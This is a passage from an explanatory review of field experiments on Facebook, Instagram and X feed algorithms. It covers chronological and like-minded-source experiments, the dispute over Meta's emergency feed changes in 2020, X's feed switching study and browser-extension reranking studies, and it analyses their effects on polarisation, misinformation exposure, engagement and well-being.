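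On Facebook, the chronological feed had fewer uncivil posts than the algorithmic one, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources (accounts with repeated reports of misinformation) rose from 2.6% to about 4.4%. On Instagram, that share rose by 22%, from 1.3%, and uncivil posts did not fall. An auditor comparing the Facebook feeds could therefore have preferred either one, depending on whether they measured only incivility or only untrustworthy sources. The change did not significantly affect issue polarisation (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other), or political knowledge on either platform.

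Guess and his co-authors also tested removing reshared posts, which are the ones that can go viral, from participants' feeds. They again found no significant change in polarisation, but participants ended up knowing less about the news. Guess's explanation is that reshares include more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so people lost more good information than bad. The drop in news knowledge helps in judging the null results, because it shows that three months of a altered feed could change at least one survey measure in a group of this size.

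**Fewer like-minded sources.** *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. A Facebook model estimated each user's political leaning, and Meta lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's leaning, including non-political posts. Meta lowered these posts as far as it could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

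On a typical day, people in the control group had 267 views of posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The treatment group had 255 views, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of views, but sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap. People in the treatment group also partly counteracted the change, since they were more likely than the control group to comment on or share the like-minded posts they did see.

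These participants did not know which group they were in, so expectation effects are much less of a concern than in the deactivation experiments. Expectation effects could be larger in the chronological experiment, since a feed that suddenly puts the newest posts first is easier to notice.

### Which effects the nulls rule out

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, so effects well outside it are unlikely.

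Nyhan and colleagues measured the change in exposure precisely. The share of like-minded content fell by 0.77 SD (confidence interval 0.75 to 0.80), and the share of cross-cutting content, from sources on the other political side, rose by 0.43 SD (0.40 to 0.46). Uncivil content fell by 0.15 SD (0.13 to 0.18). Time spent on Facebook hardly changed, with an interval from a fall of 0.050 SD to a rise of 0.004 SD.

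The researchers then tested for effects on eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and for these they could exclude effects larger than about 0.1 SD. The eighth estimate, for how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates followed their ideology, was 0.056 SD (range 0.001 to 0.111) and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. If the effect is real, it is evidence against the echo-chamber theory, because people who saw less from their own side became slightly more consistent.

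Nyhan and colleagues therefore say they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. A shift of 0.12 SD would move the median person to about the 55th percentile. The 2018 deactivation experiment reported a fall of 0.16 SD in its polarisation index, so this study would have detected a change that large.

The Center for Social Media and Politics' summary describes the nulls in the other two experiments as not significant, without giving intervals. Their sample sizes give a rough idea of the precision. If 23,000 people split evenly between two groups, the interval around a simple difference in means extends about 0.026 SD on each side:

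1.96 × √(1/11,500 + 1/11,500) ≈ 0.026

Weighting the sample to resemble all Facebook users widens the interval, and adjusting for people's earlier answers narrows it, so the published intervals will differ from this figure. Even so, experiments of this size are unlikely to have missed an average effect of 0.1 SD.

Smaller effects remain possible, and so do larger effects from larger changes. Nyhan and colleagues removed about a third of like-minded content. If the effect grew in proportion, an upper limit of 0.1 SD for removing a third would allow up to 0.3 SD for removing all of it. The treatment group saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 13.5% of those were political, as in the feeds of the chronological experiment's participants, the group saw only about seven fewer like-minded political posts a day.

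A few people could also have changed a lot without moving the average. Nyhan and colleagues looked for this in 272 planned subgroup comparisons, based on characteristics such as ideology, digital literacy and prior exposure to like-minded content. None was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This is good evidence against a large effect in any subgroup they tested, but it cannot rule out one in a group they did not define.

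Interference is harder to deal with, because the participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds and both groups read whatever the algorithm had encouraged those friends to post. Milli and colleagues make this objection to the chronological experiment. Comparing individuals can miss much of an effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of an earlier Facebook experiment in which telling people that their friends had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through those people's friends. There is no reason to think that polarisation spreads as turnout did, but the feed experiments could not show whether it does.

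Three months with a different feed may not reverse the effects of years with the old one, as Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and that increasing it could have a larger effect than the one they measured.

### The dispute over the emergency changes

In a September 2024 letter to *Science* about the chronological experiment, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, many of them while the experiment was running. Meta designed these changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and the original paper had not reported them. The control condition therefore changed during the study, and for part of that time the control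 feed showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links shared at least 100 times. They classified news sites as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sites' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. A second set of ratings gave similar results.

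Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which is equivalent to the chronological feed containing 69% more. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may have caused a considerable part of this gap, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation.

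A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have widened the gap. Suppose they cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 3.4% untrustworthy content (2.6 / 0.76), and switching to the chronological feed's 4.4% would have meant a rise of 28%, not 69%. If the changes applied only from 3 November, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the rise would have been about 46%. On either assumption, the algorithmic feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin.

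These figures are only illustrative. The two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently, and one counted news links while the other counted all posts. The 24% fall comes from comparing one period with another, not from randomisation, so changes in the news may have contributed to it. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge the differences in measurement and timing, and note that a surge in election misinformation may also have affected their estimate.

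Guess and his co-authors replied that the emergency changes may limit how far their findings generalise but do not invalidate the comparison. They had already warned in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The editors of *Science* decided that no correction was needed but published an editorial, "Context matters in social media", to draw readers' attention to the caveat. Meta says it was transparent with the researchers, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

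### Which claims survive

The experiment assigned feeds at random, and both groups lived through the same election, so the difference between them is still an unbiased estimate of the effect of switching feeds that autumn. Given Bagchi and colleagues' evidence, though, the comparison should be described as one between the chronological feed and Facebook's algorithm as Meta ran it during an emergency, averaged over however many versions Meta used.

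Facebook's ordinary algorithm may well reduce exposure to untrustworthy sources, but the 40.9% figure is not a reliable measure of that reduction. Nobody outside Meta can say how large it is in a normal month.

The emergency measures affect the polarisation result less directly. If they made the algorithmic feed less inflammatory than usual, switching away from it would have undone less harm, making a null result more likely. This is less of a problem for the other two experiments, because both of their groups had ranked feeds and presumably received the same emergency changes. Those experiments also found no effect, which makes it harder to attribute the chronological feed's null result solely to changes in the control group's feed. But they too ran while Meta was trying to make Facebook less inflammatory.

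All three experiments are evidence against the popular proposal that a platform could noticeably reduce polarisation within a few months by adopting one of these feeds. They cannot rule out that the algorithm helped polarise people in the first place. Guess and colleagues wrote cautiously that algorithms "may not be the root cause". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, went further, saying the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation or have meaningful effects on it. *Science* objected to Meta's interpretation, and Wagner told Hendrix that the journal was right to do so. He also said that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause, and that an election campaign is probably the least likely time to find a fall in polarisation.

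### Why a changing system needs a dated record

Guess and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, so readers can check that they did not change it to suit the results. Meta kept no equivalent public record of changes to the feed, and Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still unknown to the public. They also warn that a company could conceivably improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are watching. They don't allege that Meta did this in 2020, when it had another obvious reason to change the feed, but without a public record, outsiders could not tell which reason was behind a change.

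Even academics inside the partnership had this problem. González-Bailón and colleagues, who studied how misinformation spread during the same election, asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures but did not receive them, although several of their co-authors worked there. They therefore reconstructed the dates from public sources, including leaks and journalism. They dated the first period of intense intervention from 9 October to 10 December, followed by a lull until 1 January. Bagchi and colleagues' period starts 25 days after 9 October and has no lull.

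The two teams also describe the changes differently. Bagchi and colleagues treat them as changes to the feed algorithm. González-Bailón and colleagues think that the feed's ranking stayed much the same, as far as they can tell, and that the emergency measures were mainly extra content moderation. A change to the ranking would have improved only the algorithmic feed and so shifted the experiment's comparison, whereas posts that Meta removed altogether would have disappeared from both groups' feeds. González-Bailón and colleagues also found that the number of widely shared misinformation posts fell by about 90% between July and December, with much of the fall before the election. They suspect that Facebook made other important changes that nobody has documented.

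Researchers can miss a harm if they don't know when the algorithm changed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the ordinary algorithm raises polarisation by 0.04 SD compared with a chronological feed, but an emergency version with no effect runs for two thirds of the study. The average effect is then about 0.013 SD, and with an interval of ±0.026 SD the researchers would probably report a null result. If they knew when the algorithm changed and had surveyed people in both periods, they could analyse the ordinary period separately and would have a good chance of finding the harm. A chatbot trial could miss a harm in the same way if the developer updates the model halfway through.

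A useful record would have to include when each change started and stopped, which users received it, and whether it affected ranking, moderation or something else. A company could also avoid the problem by keeping the control group on one version of the feed for the whole study, as in a holdout. In an emergency, though, that would mean knowingly withholding a safeguard from thousands of people, which an ethics board might reasonably refuse.

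Researchers also need the record early enough to plan their surveys around it. Nyhan and colleagues measured political attitudes twice after the treatment began to take effect, on 4–18 November and 9–23 December. The November survey fell in the emergency period according to the dates given by both Bagchi and colleagues and González-Bailón and colleagues. Bagchi and colleagues' dates also put the December survey in that period, but González-Bailón and colleagues' dates put nearly all of it in the lull.

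## Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram took an algorithm away from people who were already using it, so it couldn't show what happens when people start using one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2023 that tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. It found that switching the algorithm on made users' opinions on current issues slightly more conservative, while switching it off for a different set of users changed almost nothing.

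### Two experiments from one random assignment

In 2023, every X user could choose between two tabs. "For you" showed the algorithmic feed, including posts from accounts the user didn't follow, and "Following" showed the chronological one. This let researchers run an experiment without X's help by paying people to stay on one tab. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and randomly assigned each to one feed. Participants earned $2.50 for using their assigned feed and completing a final survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who started, 4,965 finished.

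In T-invariant's interview *Social Networks*, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the four authors, describes the trade-offs of studying X independently. Paying participants was expensive, and outsiders can't see how X ranks posts or when it changes the ranking. But a platform that invites researchers in may already have an idea of what they will find, and it chooses when to invite them.

Before assigning the feeds, the researchers asked everyone which one they already used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological feed. Random assignment then required about half of each group to switch feeds, while the rest kept theirs. Comparing switchers with stayers gives the effect of turning the algorithm on for former chronological users and of turning it off for former algorithmic users.

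### What changed and what did not

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the final survey | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
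| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

In every row of answers, the difference between the first two groups is statistically significant and the difference between the last two is not. The researchers also combined all their questions about policy and current news into one index, which reduces the risk of picking out a chance result. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.017 SD in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

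Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own side than the other. Engagement rose by 0.14 SD when the algorithm was switched on and fell by 0.06 SD when it was switched off, though the fall was not significant. Well-being, a preregistered main outcome, did not change significantly in either experiment.

Philine Widmer, another of the study's authors, told Dolan (2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*) that the effects on opinion are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats, who made up 46% of the sample, hardly changed their opinions. The sample was too small to test these differences between groups reliably.

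### How the effect might outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm shows users posts from political activists, and that some users follow those activists. The activists' posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed after the user switches the algorithm off. Switching it off would therefore remove little of its influence on someone who had used it for years.

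To find out what the algorithm promotes, the researchers paid some participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts on each tab. At the start, 784 people ran it, and at the end, 599 did. A language model, Llama 3, then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account. Out of every 100 posts, the algorithmic feed had about 17 conservative posts, compared with 15 in the chronological feed, and only one more liberal post. It also had 27 posts from political activists, compared with 22. The largest of these differences was in posts from news outlets, with 11 in the algorithmic feed and 27 in the chronological feed.

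The missing news could therefore have shifted opinion as much as the extra activists did. Zhuravskaya says separating the two effects would require an experiment with an algorithm the researchers control.

The researchers collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants who agreed to share them. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. They did not follow significantly more liberal accounts, although the algorithm promoted liberal activists too. Among former algorithmic users, those who switched it off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on, which suggests that they didn't unfollow the activists they had started following under the algorithm. But the researchers collected each list only once, after the trial, so they could not directly observe whether anyone followed new accounts or kept following them.

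The best evidence for the mechanism comes from the "Following" tab. The extension saved both tabs, so the researchers could see the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm. Those feeds had about 9 more posts per 100 from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. There was no such difference before the study. The algorithm doesn't choose the posts on this tab, so the change most likely came from whom people followed. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 posts. If the 599 people who ran the extension at the end were split like the full sample, only about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

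This evidence doesn't show that following conservative accounts changed anyone's opinions. People in the switched-on group were still using the algorithm when they answered the final survey, so the feed could have shifted their views directly. Only about four more people in 100 followed any conservative account, although some who already followed one may have added others.

### Whether the two effects really differ

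As with the result for young women who left Instagram, the difference between the two effects needs a direct test. Gauthier and colleagues put theirs in a supplement, and the article's main estimates allow a rough version. If switching off simply reversed switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. For the political index, they add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 SD. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is about 0.043 for the first effect and 0.023 for the second, so for the sum it is:

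√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The sum is nearly three standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the asymmetry in opinions is unlikely to be due to chance. For engagement, the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.2, so switching off may well undo the extra engagement. For the question about the Trump investigations alone, the p-value is about 0.1.

A real difference could still have another cause, because the two experiments involved different people. The former chronological users had chosen that feed, were more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%), used X more often, and relied on it more for hard news. Random assignment makes the comparison within each experiment fair, but it doesn't make the two groups comparable.

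Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on measured characteristics, and the results held, but they acknowledge that they could not do the same for unmeasured traits. For example, people who want more control over what they see might both choose the chronological feed and respond differently to the algorithm. The philosopher Belén Laspra raises the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), and adds that strong ideological leanings could have the same effect. If they are right, the algorithm may never have moved the other 76%.

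The table provides weak evidence against that explanation. On Zelensky, the people who switched the algorithm on ended up at 40.9%, almost the same as its long-term users at 41.0%. A lasting effect would produce this pattern, but so would a pre-existing difference between the groups if it happened to be the right size.

The former chronological users had probably seen the algorithmic feed before too, since it was the default and they had to choose to leave it. If the algorithm's influence lasts, some of them should already have been influenced, and switching it back on should have affected them less. Perhaps their earlier exposure was brief, or X's algorithm had changed since. Either way, the experiment did not test people who were new to the algorithm.

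### A split that the public plan does not mention

The trial's registration, *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler, 2023), describes a single comparison between the two feeds over six weeks. Its public part doesn't mention dividing people by the feed they used before the trial, but other parts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the team planned to do this. Widmer told Dolan that the team hadn't expected such a one-sided result.

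The single comparison would probably have come out null. Averaging the effect of having the algorithm over both groups gives:

0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 ≈ 0.017 SD

The confidence interval around this estimate runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.06, so the main finding depends on the split. There is a good reason to split people by earlier exposure, and a p-value of 0.004 would remain significant after a correction for ten such splits. The asymmetry still needs a replication that preregisters the split.

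Compliance is a smaller problem. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those who ran the extension had the right setting at that moment. People who ignore their assignment make the groups more alike, so they would tend to hide an effect of switching the algorithm on rather than create one. Noncompliance matters more for the null result, because people told to switch the algorithm off could have drifted back to the default tab. But the confidence interval for switching off only extends to about −0.03 SD. Even if the assignment changed the feed of only 70% of that group, the limit for those whose feed changed would be −0.03 / 0.7 ≈ −0.04 SD, far too small to reverse a shift of 0.12 SD.

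### Nobody switched on and then off

Some accounts of the study go further than its design allows. A press summary from Nature Asia describes effects that "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", and T-invariant calls the shift irreversible. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from one of the authors' universities, also reports that the influence persisted after the algorithm was turned off. But the experiment didn't move anyone from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back, so it could not measure whether people's newly shifted opinions lasted after they switched back. Zhuravskaya says the team cannot claim to know how long the effect lasts.

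A third group could settle this. One group would keep the chronological feed for 14 weeks, another would use the algorithmic feed throughout, and the third would use the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and then return to the chronological one. If the second group ended up 0.12 SD more conservative than the first, and the third group 0.09 SD, then three quarters of the effect would have persisted after the switch back. If the third group matched the first, the effect would have faded, regardless of which accounts its members still followed. Drawing all three groups from the same pool of people would also remove the problem of self-selection.

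### Whether X intended the shift

The experiment shows that the algorithm influenced opinions, but not whether anyone at X wanted it to. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months when the trial ran, and he endorsed Trump about a year later. According to Zhuravskaya, the study can't tell apart an algorithm that favours conservatives by design and a politically neutral one that promotes whatever keeps people on the platform.

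Some evidence supports the second explanation. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, as one would expect from a system trained on engagement. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a tilt towards right-wing content when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for attention. None of this rules out a deliberate choice in 2023. Zhuravskaya says that establishing one would require internal records, such as logs of changes to the algorithm, or access to management decisions.

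*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the two tabs again and also found a tilt in content. "For you" had about 14% more political content, and for left-leaning users the algorithm increased right-leaning content by more than 22%. The audit measured only what the feeds contained, so it can't show whether today's algorithm still changes opinions.

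### Why a null from removal is ambiguous

A removal experiment can show a company whether switching an algorithm off would help its current users within the period studied, but a null result does not show that the algorithm never changed them. Suppose an algorithm shifts users' opinions by 0.12 SD in their first few weeks and the shift persists. Years later, researchers switch it off for a random half of them. Both halves keep the shift, so the experiment finds no difference between them, just as it would if the algorithm had never affected anyone.

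Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Meta's chronological feed had no detectable political effect. Their results provide only limited support for this explanation, because Meta's experiment mainly measured changes in polarisation, and on X even switching the algorithm on left affective polarisation unchanged. They also argue that leaving Facebook altogether can change people's politics because it removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. The fall in polarisation in the 2018 deactivation experiment fits this argument, but the larger 2020 experiment did not replicate it.

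Interference limited Meta's feed experiments and is a problem here too. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking gradually changes what is available to everyone. A user who switches to the chronological feed still follows accounts that have learned to write for the algorithm.

Researchers need a comparison group with little or no exposure to a system to find out whether it has already changed its users. X happened to have a rough comparison group because a quarter of the participants had chosen the other tab. A company that gives everyone the same system from the first day would have to create the group itself, by keeping a random set of users off the system from launch onwards or by randomising what new users get when they join.

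## Changing feeds from the user's browser, without the platform

Researchers who pay people to switch tabs on X can compare only the two feeds that X offers. To find out which posts in a feed affect people, they need to control the ranking themselves. Several teams have done this by having participants install a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before it appears on the screen. The platform doesn't have to give permission or supply data.

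### How an extension reorders a feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used an extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. A preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the procedure:

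1. The user opens the "For you" tab on X's website. X sends a batch of posts, and the extension intercepts it.
2. The extension forwards the batch to the researchers' server, where a language model picks out the political posts.
3. The model checks each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expresses at least four of the eight counts as hostile.
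4. The server moves the hostile posts and returns the batch, which the browser displays as if X had sent it in that order.

This added about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. The control group had the same delay, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups. The team has released its code for other researchers to use, according to the University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026).

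### Lowering and raising hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues recruited Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans from two online survey panels in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. For three days the extension only recorded what people saw. On average, hostile posts made up about a tenth of the feed. The extension then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days.

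The 1,256 people who finished were in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that people had to scroll a lot to reach them. In the second, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics. The researchers took the added posts from other participants' feeds because X doesn't give outsiders access to all its posts.

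The main outcome was how warmly people felt towards the opposing party, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The researchers asked about this during the experiment, through short surveys placed among the posts, and again the day after it. The in-feed surveys also included questions about emotions, rated from 0 to 100. The table gives differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

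| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, the day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

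Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Piccardi and colleagues liken the change in warmth to about three years of change in American polarisation.

Both day-after results only just reach significance, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.036. They are more convincing together, because the two experiments used different people and moved warmth in opposite directions, as predicted. Combining them gives a p-value of about 0.003. The size of the effect is less certain. A pilot with 70 people suggested that the samples would detect a 2-degree effect 95% of the time, but with intervals this wide, the chance was closer to 50%. With so little power, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

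The emotional effects seem to have been brief. When the researchers asked people after the experiment how often they had felt various emotions on social media that week, they found no significant differences. The in-feed surveys were also well suited to catching momentary reactions. In the experiment that lowered exposure, the extension put each survey right after the position of a hostile post, so people in the control group had often just scrolled past one.

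Expectation effects are less of a worry here than in the deactivation experiments, because participants knew the extension might change their feed but not in which direction. Afterwards, 74.2% said they had noticed no impact on their experience, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

The evidence on engagement differs between versions of the study. In the preprint, neither experiment significantly changed time on X, the number of visits, or the rates of liking and reposting. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The preprint's figures differed in the same direction, with the treatment group liking 4.15% of posts and the control group 4.96%. A platform that demoted hostile posts might therefore lose a little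 engagement, but experiments lasting a week with a few hundred people per group are too short and small to estimate how much.

### What engagement ranking selects and what users say they want

Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts affect people, but not that X's ranking favours such posts. Their data on this were mixed, since political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

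The audit by Milli and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the ranking, and about whether engagement is the wrong thing to optimise. They also used an extension, but only to record posts. Their survey, described earlier, mixed each user's ten algorithmic and ten chronological posts in random order. For each post, people said whether they wanted to see more like it, what emotions it expressed, and how it made them feel.

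Compared with the chronological posts, the posts the algorithm chose were more hostile towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) and more partisan (0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). They also felt happier (0.12 SD) and angrier (0.27 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would be happier but less angry, since a company wants its users to come back. The team tested 26 outcomes, and all the significant results survived a strict correction for multiple tests.

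The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten posts that person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithmic feed. So ranking by engagement showed people more anger than they would have chosen, even from the same small pool of posts.

The feed based on what people said they wanted was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. What people say they want is therefore a proxy metric too, and optimising for it could leave them hearing less from their opponents. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. People could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many posts tied. Breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility made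 the feed much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

The optimisation target may not explain the whole difference, for two reasons. Twitter's algorithm could also show posts from accounts that people didn't follow, so the two feeds drew on different pools of posts. And people may say they want calmer posts because it sounds better, though they would then probably have rejected attacks on the other side too, and they did not.

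Later evidence about X supports the same conclusion. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users and describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, wrote in a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies were spreading it. Bier also said that X had since reduced the problem by giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the improvement, but Bier's account fits X's published ranking formula, which rewards predicted replies.

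### Hiding toxic posts

If angry posts hold people's attention, removing them should reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 742 people, most of them recruited through Twitter ads (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). After two weeks of recording, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random half of the participants for six weeks. A classifier trained on comments that people had labelled predicted what share of readers would call a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make them leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second, and closed the gap so that nothing seemed missing.

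The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Facebook users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on the site, a 9% drop, and saw 27% fewer ads. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that cleans up its feed may therefore lose users' time to competitors that don't.

The posts and comments written by people in the treatment group also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, partly, perhaps, because they had fewer insults to answer. Either way, the drop is direct evidence of interference, which the 2020 feed experiments couldn't measure.

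Lower engagement doesn't show that people were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts later. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked the content that had drawn them in. Profanity had no such effect, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. A system trained on clicks would count both kinds of post as successes.

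A newer experiment by an overlapping team found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.003), and the share of people above a screening threshold for moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

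The study had an unusually good control condition, because the extension hid a similar number of posts at random for some of the control group. This had no effect on mental health, so a thinner or disrupted feed probably didn't cause the result. The researchers' explanation is that hiding toxic posts isolates users, because these posts often come from people they know or from their own political side. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers.

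The result still needs a replication. An effect of 0.15 SD is larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook altogether in either deactivation experiment, and leaving Facebook also removes its toxic posts. Both findings can be true only if other parts of Facebook do enough harm to outweigh the loss from removing toxic posts. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that removing seemingly harmful content will make people feel better.

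### Five new rankings for six months

The largest extension experiment so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such changes can work over a longer period. It altered participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. The 9,386 participants formed a control group and five treatment groups, each with a different ranking. One ranking raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that appealed to both parties' supporters, and the fifth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes about those supporters.

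Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD (p < 0.05). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Adding news had the largest effect (0.044 SD), followed by the ranking that both raised constructive posts and demoted outrage (0.042 SD). The researchers had planned to pool the five groups, so they didn't choose this comparison to suit the result. But with ten main outcomes, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result at this level even if the rankings had no effect on any of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the outcomes are independent). Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

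The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. The lack of a detectable effect on well-being is some evidence against the alarming result on mental health, though only one of the five rankings targeted toxic posts, and it moved them down the feed without hiding them. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly in the groups that got extra news or posts contradicting stereotypes. A ranking can evidently make people a little less hostile even if they like the feed less.

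Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. So a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best even for holding attention, and how a less divisive feed affects time spent may depend on the platform.

### Where the method falls short

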